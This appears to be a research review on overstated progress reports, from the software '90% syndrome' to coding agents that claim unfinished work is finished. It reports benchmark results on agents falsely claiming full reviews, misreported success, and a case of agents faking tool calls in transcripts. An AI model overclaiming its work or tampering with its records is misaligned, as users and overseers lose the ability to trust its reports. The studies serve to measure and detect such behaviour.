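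There is very little direct evidence on how often this happens. The experiments on persistence in this section scored allocations of money, completed tasks or final answers, and none compared the doubts an agent expressed during the work with what it told the user at the end. The closest evidence comes from Cole and colleagues, whose agents made equally inflated forecasts whether or not they had named a risk to their work. A researcher had asked those agents for a forecast, so the result doesn't show what they would have volunteered.

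*UltraHorizon* could provide some of the missing evidence, because its agents could write notes on their hypotheses before submitting their conclusions. The grading covered only whether the conclusions were right. A researcher could find the rules that an agent had marked as uncertain in its notes and check whether it submitted them as settled.

The same check would work for any agent that leaves a transcript. For example, if in 60 of 200 runs the agent writes down a clear doubt about its approach but keeps to it, and 24 of those 60 final reports mention the doubt, the disclosure rate is 40 per cent. The researcher would have to exclude doubts that the agent later resolved, for instance by running a test that the approach passed. The count would miss any doubt that the agent never wrote down.

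A low rate could reflect missing information rather than concealment. In a system like the one in *OdysseyArena*, which removes earlier reasoning from the context, an agent could write down a serious doubt at step 10 and have no record of it by step 11. To test this, the experimenter could put the doubt back into the context just before the agent writes its final report. If the agent then mentions it, the earlier omission was mainly due to the software removing the doubt. If the agent still leaves it out, the experimenter could ask directly whether the approach has any known problems. If the agent then answers correctly, it can retrieve the information but tends to leave it out of its report.

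## Software projects reported as ninety per cent complete

A manager deciding whether to stop a struggling project needs to know how much work is left, and usually has to rely on someone else's report. In software, such reports have been a joke for decades. Carnegie Mellon University's *Cost Control, Monitoring, and Accounting* repeats an old definition of a project as a set of vaguely related activities that are "ninety percent complete, over budget and late". According to the consultancy Think Insights, engineers at Bell Labs in the early 1980s passed around their colleague Tom Cargill's line that the first 90 per cent of the code takes 90 per cent of the time and the last 10 per cent takes the other 90, and a magazine column made the line famous in 1985.

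Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe a pattern in which a project reaches about 90 per cent completion on schedule, then stalls and finishes after about twice the planned time. They cite cases from software, construction, consumer electronics and semiconductors. A senior manager at one company told them that its products took 225 per cent of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85 per cent.

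Ford and Sterman also reconstructed the progress of two projects at a semiconductor firm, where much of the design work is writing code. They gave the projects code names.

| | Python | Rattlesnake |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 39 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Apparently complete at the planned end | 73% | 79% |
| Actually finished | Week 69 | Week 81 |

Neither project had reached 90 per cent by its deadline, so the number in the name is only approximate. The stall is still clear, because Rattlesnake needed about nine more weeks at the pace it had kept until its deadline, but took 47.

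### A low estimate and a poor gauge

In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, Abdel-Hamid (1988) studied the problem with a simulation of software development, which he applied to a NASA project. His system dynamics model represents a project as quantities that grow or shrink, such as finished and remaining work, and calculates how they affect each other over time. He concluded that two factors together cause the syndrome. Managers underestimate the job, and they can't see how much of the work is done, so they measure progress imprecisely.

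A half-written program may look much like a nearly finished one, whereas anyone can see that a wall is half built. A manager who can't see how much of the work is done may judge progress by something easy to count, such as the days spent on it.

Suppose a firm plans 100 days for a job that will take one programmer 160. She reports her progress as days spent divided by days planned. On day 40 she reports 40 per cent, when the true figure is 40/160, or 25 per cent. On day 90 she reports 90 per cent, when the true figure is 56 per cent and 70 days of work remain.

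This happens only when both of Abdel-Hamid's factors are present: a low estimate and progress measured by days spent. Days spent would have been a fair measure of progress if the estimate had been right, and the firm would have noticed the low estimate early if it had measured the work itself.

On day 100 the programmer's formula gives 100 per cent for an unfinished program, so she has to change it. She might divide the days spent by the days spent plus the days she thinks are left. If she always thinks she needs ten more days, as someone prone to the planning fallacy might, she will report these figures:

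| Day | Reported progress | True progress | Days really left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 56% | 70 |
| 110 | 92% | 69% | 50 |
| 130 | 93% | 81% | 30 |
| 150 | 94% | 94% | 10 |

She spends more than a third of the job between 90 and 94 per cent, and believes every report she makes.

Her reports can also lead a careful manager to fund a failing project. Suppose the finished program is worth 50 days of her pay. On day 90, her report implies that ten days of work remain. The manager correctly ignores the money already spent and continues, because finishing would cost less than the program is worth. But 70 days of work actually remain, so the manager should stop. An outsider might mistake the decision to continue for escalation of commitment, when the manager was relying on a wrong estimate of the remaining cost.

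Asking the programmer to judge the percentage instead of calculating it may not help. *Statusing Progress*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), points out that a team can call a five-day task 80 per cent complete after leaving all the difficult work for the last day. The problem gets worse with longer tasks. GAO considers "25 per cent complete" a reasonable estimate for a four-day task but entirely ambiguous for a 50-day one.

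### Finished tasks that come back

The plan for Rattlesnake assumed that each stage, from defining the product to producing it, would happen once. But when the firm tested the first prototype, it found major problems and had to revise the design. It found more problems when it tested the second prototype, and had to revise the design again. Much of the work behind the 79 per cent was therefore not finished.

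Tasks that a team counts as done but will have to redo are called undiscovered rework. They can produce the syndrome even if the team estimates every task correctly. Suppose a job has 100 tasks that take a day each, one task in five turns out to be faulty each time the team does it, and nobody tests anything until the end. On day 90 the team has completed 90 tasks, of which only 72 are sound. It will have to redo about 20 tasks, then about 4 of those, then perhaps 1 more. The whole job takes about 125 days, so on day 90 there are about 35 days left instead of 10.

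Ford and Sterman simulated this rework cycle. In their model, a team completes a task and checks it, then either fixes it or passes it on to the next stage. The checks miss some faults. When a team at a later stage finds one, the two teams have to agree on what to change, and the corrected work has to go through the later stages again. A fault in a chip's design, for example, requires a new layout, new masks (the templates for making the chip) and a new prototype before anyone can test the chip again. Each of these steps takes a minimum time however many people are available, so adding staff late in the project does little to speed it up.

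Firms often try to save time by starting later stages before earlier ones are finished. In the simulation, 50 per cent more overlap shortened the project by 22 per cent. But the errors that reached the customer rose from 5 to 6.7 per cent of the project's scope, because more work was based on faulty earlier work before anyone noticed. Time pressure also makes teams check less. One engineer told the researchers that his team would probably skip an analysis of possible failures for the first prototype because it didn't have time.

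### Faults that people know about and hide

Ford and Sterman conclude that the way tasks depend on one another can be enough to cause the syndrome, even in skilled, well-staffed projects. The simulation's close match to Python is weak evidence for this, because they fitted the model to Python by assuming that staff also concealed half of the faults they found, as their companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (2003), explains. That figure was an estimate, although they say their fieldwork suggests that the real share is often higher.

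Two further runs of the model provide better evidence. One had no concealment, and in the other every team before the final testers concealed every fault it found. In the model, concealment means passing on a task as finished while knowing it is faulty. It doesn't make anyone more likely to introduce a fault.

| | No concealment | Full concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Finished (planned for week 39) | About week 62 | About week 77 |
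| Work done, including rework, as a share of project scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left in the product, as a share of project scope | Under 1% | 6.8% |

In this model, the project finishes 23 weeks late without any concealment, and full concealment adds another 15. An unrealistic plan and honest rework therefore account for most of the delay even when the teams are as dishonest as possible. Concealment has more effect on when the delay becomes visible. It makes progress look faster for most of the original 39 weeks, then brings the project almost to a halt. Apparent progress even falls for ten weeks as testers find faults that other teams hid.

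The paper takes its title from a large defence contractor, where people called the weekly meeting of project team leaders "the liars' club". Each leader hid that their own part was late, and knew that the others were doing the same. They all hoped that someone else would have to admit a delay first, because the schedule would then slip for everyone and the others could catch up without taking any blame.

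Ford and Sterman compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If every team keeps quiet, the schedule stands and nobody gets into trouble. A team that exposes another's faults does better still, because it gains time to fix its own while the other team takes the blame. If they all expose one another, management is angry with everyone. But silence is safer because these teams work together for years and can retaliate. This cooperation harms the project, although cooperation is usually the good outcome in such games.

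People also hide faults for more ordinary reasons. At an electronics company, design engineers put off revealing problems to avoid the paperwork each change required. A manager at a carmaker described an unwritten rule that engineers shouldn't mention a problem until they have the solution. These accounts show why people hide faults, but they come from too few companies to show how common this is.

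### How often project managers slant their reports

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a 2007 study in which Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers. The managers wrote biased reports 60 per cent of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

These figures show how often managers slanted their reports, but not by how much. A manager who rounds 84 per cent up to 85 would count the same as one who hides a six-month delay.

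An unbiased report can also be badly wrong. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) separates error, which is a manager's mistake about the true status, from bias, which is the slant the manager then adds, and calls the combined effect distortion. If a project is 56 per cent complete, and its manager believes it is 75 per cent but reports 85, the error is 19 points, the bias is 10 and the distortion is 29. The programmer who reported 90 per cent on day 90 had an error of 34 points and no bias.

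A biased report can be more accurate than an unbiased one. If the same manager believed the project was 75 per cent complete but cautiously reported 60, the bias would cancel most of the error. MIT Sloan Management Review makes a similar point, that pessimists give the most accurate reports because their bias tends to offset their mistakes.

The 60 per cent figure therefore can't show how much of the syndrome is deliberate. The framework is a probabilistic model, and its results suggest that distortion can be very large and depends heavily on how much bias managers add. To find out how much they add in practice, a researcher could ask a project's developers for anonymous estimates of progress every week. The difference between the official figure and these estimates would approximate the bias. Once the project was finished, the researcher could work out its true status in each week and compare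 the anonymous estimates with it to find the error.

There is better evidence that some of the slant is intended to influence the reader. The MIT article describes a survey in which project managers were more likely to bias their reports optimistically when the executive in charge had more power over their careers. In another study, people were less likely to report a problem if they thought they were responsible for it or that there was still time to fix it. Honest mistakes about progress should not depend much on who will read the report or who will take the blame.

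*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information systems professionals who had worked on government projects, found more bias on projects that were large, important or poorly controlled. This could be because people have more reason to hide bad news on such projects, or because progress on a large, loosely run project is harder to measure.

The evidence suggests that errors in measuring progress can alone produce the ninety per cent syndrome, and that people deliberately distort their reports often enough to make many cases worse. Nobody has measured how much each contributes on real projects.

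Accurate warnings sometimes don't change what officials say about a project. In late March 2013, outside consultants gave a clear warning about HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Yet some members of Congress said they had been told as late as September that the project was on track. The site launched in October and barely worked for its first weeks.

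### Counting only finished work

The usual remedy is to stop giving credit for unfinished work. Modern Analyst, a website for business analysts, recommends splitting a job into tasks of no more than a day or two and counting each as done or not done. Planning Planet's *Measuring & Capturing Progress & Updating The Schedule* ranks eleven ways of measuring progress. Counting completed units comes first and expert judgment seventh, just above methods based on ratios of cost or hours.

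Suppose the 100-day job is to build 20 screens for an app. The firm planned five days for each screen, but each really takes eight. By day 40 the programmer has finished five screens instead of the planned eight, so the true figure is 25 per cent. At that pace all 20 will take 160 days. The manager learns on day 40 that the estimate was too low, while most of the money is still unspent.

But the plan might instead have been too short because the firm left out some screens. Suppose each screen does take five days, but the app needs 32 screens and the firm listed only 20. On day 90 the programmer has finished 18 of the 20 listed screens, so the count gives 90 per cent, just as the timesheet did. Counting finished screens corrects the figure for work done but not the figure for total work, so a manager also has to watch how fast the list is growing.

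Partial credit for unfinished tasks leaves some room to overstate progress. Under the 50/50 method on Planning Planet's list, a task earns half its credit when it starts and the rest when it is finished. A programmer who has finished 11 of 20 screens could raise the reported figure from 55 to 78 per cent by briefly starting work on the other nine. The 0/100 method removes that incentive by giving no credit until a task is finished.

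To deal with undiscovered rework, a team has to test each task before counting it. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, perfect testing along the way would have cut the day-90 figure from 90 per cent to 72. But real tests miss faults, and a stricter definition of "done" gives people a reason to make the tests easier. O'Reilly's *Human Factors in Project Evaluation and Control* warns of a similar weakness in earned value management, a widely used method that credits a project with the budgeted cost of the work it has completed. Staff have a strong incentive to report more progress than they have made, and project managers sometimes press them to do so. Counting only accepted tasks may therefore change little if the same people do the work and approve it.

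The evidence that these measures help is weak. Jones observes in *Minimizing the Risk of Software Litigation* that software failures that end up in court always seem to share six deficiencies, including progress tracking that didn't reveal the project's true status. But without a comparison with projects that stayed out of court, this can't show that better tracking would have saved the failed ones. Abdel-Hamid tested two strategies for curing the syndrome, but on a simulated project. Ford and Sterman's simulations show what a project could gain if people stopped hiding faults, but not what would make them stop.

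The survey of 91 professionals gives some support for closer control, since they reported more bias on projects that lacked it. But a study of state government managers who answered to an oversight board, also described in the MIT article, found several cases in which audits made reporting worse. Staff tried to keep the auditors from learning a project's true status. The auditors decided that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and scrutinized them more closely, and the staff became more defensive.

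Ford and Sterman suggest that some checks can be built into the work itself. When Boeing designed the 777 airliner, its engineers used computer models to find places where two of the aircraft's systems needed the same space. These clashes appeared on the screen, so finding them did not depend on anyone admitting to them.

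## Coding agents that report unfinished work as finished

An agent's transcript can show that its report is false. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test of overclaiming, on this idea. In each of its five tasks, an agent receives a folder of files and is asked to write a one-page brief.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
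| Review the set-up files for a company's servers | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Turn a software team's backlog into a work plan | 519 | 3 |

An agent could finish any of these tasks. Nothing in the set-up is broken, unlike in tests where researchers disable a tool to see whether the agent hides the problem. Even the largest set of files fills only 76 per cent of the smallest context window (the most text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models tested. The instructions also ask the agent how it scoped its review, so an agent that does not mention a gap has not fully answered.

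Eight proprietary models each worked in their maker's coding software, and four open-weight models worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That makes 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, a program found every line of text that appeared in only one file, and counted a file as opened if a tool call returned at least one of its unique lines. A search that returned one such line was enough, but a folder listing that showed only the file's name was not. When a run left any file unopened, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) used the agent's report and the lists of opened and unopened files to decide whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, not mentioned the unopened files, or admitted that it hadn't opened them.

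Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent. In those runs, they falsely claimed a full review 52.8 per cent of the time, did not mention the unopened files 27.5 per cent, and admitted leaving them unopened 19.6 per cent. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading, a total of 80.4 per cent.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
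|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
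| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

In the most extreme example, Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra made a subtler claim, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. By contrast, Opus 5 once reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that 113 unread proofs in one folder were the main gap in its review.

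A reviewer asked to identify a service's most significant risks may reasonably search for likely problems instead of opening every file. The 67.9 per cent figure therefore measures how often a claim of full review would have been false, not how often the agents did poor work.

The count of false claims may also be too low, because a file counts as opened once the agent has seen one line of it. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57 per cent of their lines, but its run counted as complete because it had opened every file.

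### The defects that agents missed

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. The extra misses came from code the agents had not received, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had received all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8 per cent otherwise.

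Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, partly because admissions were relatively common in the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. But readers of those agents' reports at least knew that someone still had to check the remaining files. In one server review, Fable 5 claimed a full read after leaving 22 files unopened. One of the 22 contained the only planted defect, a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. A reader who believed the report would have had no reason to look for it.

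### Handing parts of the review to other agents

Some agents can pass parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 trials with six of the models, requiring subagents in half of the trials and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
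| Runs with unopened files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

They conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. But the last row (calculated from their counts) matters more to a user, and it shows fewer misleading reports with subagents.

The 80.7 and 93.8 per cent figures are also hard to compare because they describe different sets of runs. Using subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. In the reviews that remained incomplete, the gap may often have been in a subagent's share of the work. If the subagent reported that it had read everything, the main agent might have had no sign of the gap, and the main agent's report would then be wrong because it lacked information.

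### How far the results reach

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to produce this behaviour, using large, nested folders and defects spread over several files. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce it, so the 80.4 per cent rate can't be used as an estimate for ordinary work. Five tasks are also too few to show how much the rate varies between kinds of work.

They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The ranking of the three Claude models changed between tests. In the main test, Opus 5 gave misleading reports in 59 per cent of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the three. When the instructions forbade subagents, its rate was 75 per cent, the highest of the three.

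Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty. The judge assessed each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of the runs. It could still be consistently too strict. When its verdicts on a run differed, they mostly differed on whether the agent had claimed a full review or just left out the gap. The combined rate of misleading reports is therefore more reliable than the separate rates of false claims and omissions.

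### Reports from developers' own projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined reports that agents wrote for real users. They drew sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the preceding work, and another checked the results.

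Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. This rate isn't directly comparable with the OverclaimBench rates, because "unfaithful" is broader than overclaiming and includes any claim about the work that goes beyond what the record supports, such as an unproven explanation of a bug. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not settle some claims from the record. The sample also covers only public projects whose developers chose to share their logs.

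Yang and colleagues used a different collection to classify agents' false claims. It contained 339 claims from 258 cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced that all changes were in place, but some of the page's input boxes hadn't changed |
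| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without ruling out the others |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent called a new version healthy because of a check on the old one |

Overstated success probably makes up less than 69.3 per cent of all unfaithful claims, because users notice a feature that doesn't work more readily than a wrong count. The researchers also took these cases from an earlier study's category of inaccurate self-reporting, which that study defined as misreporting the status of one's own work, with success as the example.

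The earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, and inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58 per cent of them. This figure is not a share of all sessions or reports, and it excludes false reports that the developer believed or corrected without comment.

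The share of episodes involving false reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't show that false reports became more common. The overall rate of episodes fell over that period, so false reports could have become rarer while other problems declined faster. When Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either. False reports made up a larger share of episodes in command-line tools than in code editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly from the later months, so the change in tools may account for some of the rise.

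### A finished job in the wrong place

In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request (a proposal to add a set of changes to a project) that conflicted with newer code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main project, so the pull request was not updated.

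The user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, which changed nothing. It then worked out which copy the pull request used, sent the changes there, and checked that the pull request contained them. It would have found the problem if it had made that check before writing its first report. The 225 passing tests could not reveal the problem because none of them tested where the agent had sent the changes.

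Sorting out a disputed report took 4.3 more user messages on average, with a median of 3. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6, so a few long repairs raised the average. Neither figure includes the time the developer spent reading, testing or thinking. About 40 per cent of the users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18 per cent in other sessions, though some of it was probably about the broken software.

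### Checking claims against the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the transcript up to that point. For example, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls. FaithDetector found that the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button.

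The researchers compared it with the same model when that model was given the same material and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from the randomly sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Flagged claims that were really unfaithful | 91% | 79% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and wrongly flagged about 42 others, in some cases because it required too much proof. In one case, an agent claimed that an installation had created a file that it normally creates. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

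The tool may perform worse in other settings. Yang and colleagues caution that it may share errors with their own annotations, which would inflate its scores. They haven't tested whether its warnings help developers make better decisions.

### Claiming success after a failed task

The studies above compare a report with the record of the work. Advani (2026) instead compared the report with the outcome in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. He uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent signals that it has completed a task but an automatic check of the resulting data shows that it failed.

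His main source was tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer requests. Models from eight families failed 1,730 of 9,876 attempts. The agents claimed success in 45 per cent of their failures on airline tasks and about 48 per cent of those on retail tasks. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

An agent can falsely report success without overclaiming. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong booking and reports that the cancellation went through has failed its task and claimed success, but its transcript may support everything it reported. Advani sorted the tau2-bench failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed". This method can't distinguish an honest mistake from a claim that the agent's own record contradicts.

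On telephone support tasks, agents claimed success in only 3 per cent of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because the tasks differ from the rest in other ways too and produced only 15 false successes.

He repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents use apps for jobs such as shopping and payments. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so he didn't have to interpret their wording. They had recorded "success" in 75.8 per cent of the failed runs that had a recorded status. The agents used old models, including GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

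The share of failures that agents reported as finished was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88 per cent, and lowest on the hardest, at 70 per cent. An agent that fails an easy task may often have overlooked something, and so have no reason to record a failure. The higher rate on easy tasks therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that agents overclaim when the work is difficult.

### Does training reward the appearance of success?

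In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a general cause, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks models have learned to make their work look successful, sometimes instead of doing it well or describing it honestly. He pictures this as a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning, rather than a plan to deceive.

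Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very hard tasks that he left running unattended. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

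Training could unintentionally teach an agent to report unfinished work as finished. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts the same review four times in post-training and reads 60 of 100 files each time. Two of its reports admit the gap and two claim a full review. A grader who sees only the reports gives the honest ones 5 points and the others 8. The average is 6.5, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely, so the agent becomes more likely to claim a full review without learning to read more files. If the grader checked the transcripts and gave the false claims 2 points, the same training would make the agent more likely to admit the gap.

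According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company tried to correct the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6 per cent of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. About half of the misleading reports falsely claimed a full review. The training didn't remove the problem, but it may have reduced it. OverclaimBench can't show whether it did, because it included no OpenAI model from before the change. Its tasks are also possible but long, and a model could have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

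Experiments support parts of this explanation. Advani showed that model judges can be fooled in the way the explanation requires. He asked five models whether agents had completed their tasks, and none did much better than chance at telling false successes from real ones (the best AUROC was 0.64). A simple program that counted words and word pairs reached about 0.83. For the three judges he analysed, confident closing messages raised the completion score by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task was complete. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be harder to fool. Smyth and colleagues also cite work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct.

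None of these studies tested the central claim that such rewards cause agents to overclaim about their own work. Smyth and colleagues say testing it was beyond the scope of their research. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour correct code and signs of completion over honest reporting, but they had only conversation logs and no access to training. OpenAI can see how it trained its models, so its account deserves more weight, but that account concerns a single model.

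Smyth and colleagues also suggest that false claims could develop under a grader that never makes a mistake. If the training tasks are so short that the agent always finishes them, "I have reviewed everything" is always true, and the agent never learns what to write when it is false. To distinguish this explanation from fooled graders, a developer could train one model on short tasks only and another on a mix of short and long ones, checking every report against the transcript in both cases. If only the first model overclaimed on new long tasks, fooled graders could not be the cause.

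### Carelessness and limited ability

An agent may also overclaim because it doesn't keep track of what it has read and ends with the kind of sentence that usually ends a review. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model had only one short file to read, so a long and crowded context can't explain the error. It seems to have recognised a familiar proof and described that instead of the one it was given.

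Greenblatt typically found that a model admitted the work was incomplete as soon as he asked, as with the asynchronous code. This suggests that the correct information is often available to the model. But his question might have prompted a check that the model had not made before. Similarly, a careless person asked "Did you really test all forty?" may look at the list for the first time and answer honestly.

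Other examples in the Redwood Research essay are harder to attribute to carelessness. Greenblatt's software let a model stop only after it wrote that it had thoroughly completed the task and finished the checklist. The model sometimes wrote this when neither was true. In another case, a set-up script printed errors and the model reported that the job was finished. When Greenblatt asked later, it answered correctly that the script had failed.

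Limited ability can explain why an agent leaves work unfinished, but not why it reports the work as finished. An agent that can't read 519 files can still report how many it read. In their subagent experiment, Smyth and colleagues did not find that stronger models within the Claude or GPT families reported more honestly. We would expect them to if ability were the main problem. Ability may matter more when the agent misunderstands the task. Greenblatt thinks limited ability is partly why models relax the conditions of hard problems without saying so, since they may not realise that this makes the answer worthless.

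An agent whose false reports came only from carelessness should sometimes report opening fewer files than it did. OverclaimBench had no category for that error, and Advani looked for false reports only among failed tasks, so neither study can show whether the errors are one-sided. Even one-sided errors could come from carelessness, because finished reviews are more common than abandoned ones in human writing, and a model that repeated the most common wording would usually claim to have finished.

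An experimenter could add a list of the unopened files to the context just before the agent writes its report, as could be done with doubts that an agent leaves out. If the agents still made false claims, they had not simply lost count. The experimenter could then tell them that the reader is a colleague who will review the remaining files, instead of a grader, and see whether they admit to leaving files unopened.

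### What developers and METR have found

AI developers now test their models for overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models (the safety reports published with each model) include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding sessions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has also documented agents inventing accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly, and it found the most cheating on its hardest tasks.

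Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". This is consistent with the OverclaimBench results, because the older Fable 5 overclaimed too. According to Smyth and colleagues, the card also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. This supports the idea that some false reports begin with a subagent.

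Anthropic's own tests can give much more favourable results. In one, the company reportedly gave the earlier Opus 4.8 a prepared transcript of a coding job and asked it to summarise its work. The transcript contained failures a user might miss, such as tests that hadn't passed, and the model left them out only 3.7 per cent of the time. OverclaimBench did not test Opus 4.8 as an agent, so the difference in results may come partly from the model. The difference in tasks could also matter. A failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, which the model only has to repeat, but to notice an unopened file the agent has to compare the list of files with everything it has opened. If that explains the results, software that kept a running list of unopened files might prevent many false claims.

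Scores from different system cards can also be hard to compare. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations in September, after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and had to report new results for the model on the revised versions.

All of the checks on agents' reports depend on an accurate transcript, which an agent may be able to falsify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with the transcripts. Smyth and colleagues recount that METR investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript is reliable evidence only if it comes from software that the agent can't alter or imitate.

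## Employees' ratings of their own performance

Most human work leaves no record that settles how well someone did it, so researchers usually check employees' ratings of their own performance against their supervisors' ratings. In a 1985 study by Shapiro and Dessler, 65 per cent of lower-level supervisors rated their own performance as outstanding or highly satisfactory, while their bosses rated only 23 per cent of them that highly. *Self and Superior Assessment* (Fisher and Russ, 1986) describes results in the same direction for nurses, technical staff and executives, though not every study found that employees rated themselves higher.

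Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, measured how closely employees' ratings of their own performance agree with other people's ratings of it. Harris and Schaubroeck did the first, and Conway and Huffcutt did the second. Zell and Krizan give the figures for both in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014). The third and largest is Heidemeier and Moser's *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009).

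| Meta-analysis | Samples | People | Correlation between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Schaubroeck (1988) | 36 | 3,957 | 0.22 |
| Conway and Huffcutt (1997) | 50 | 10,359 | 0.22 |
| Heidemeier and Moser (2009) | 115 | 37,752 | 0.22 |

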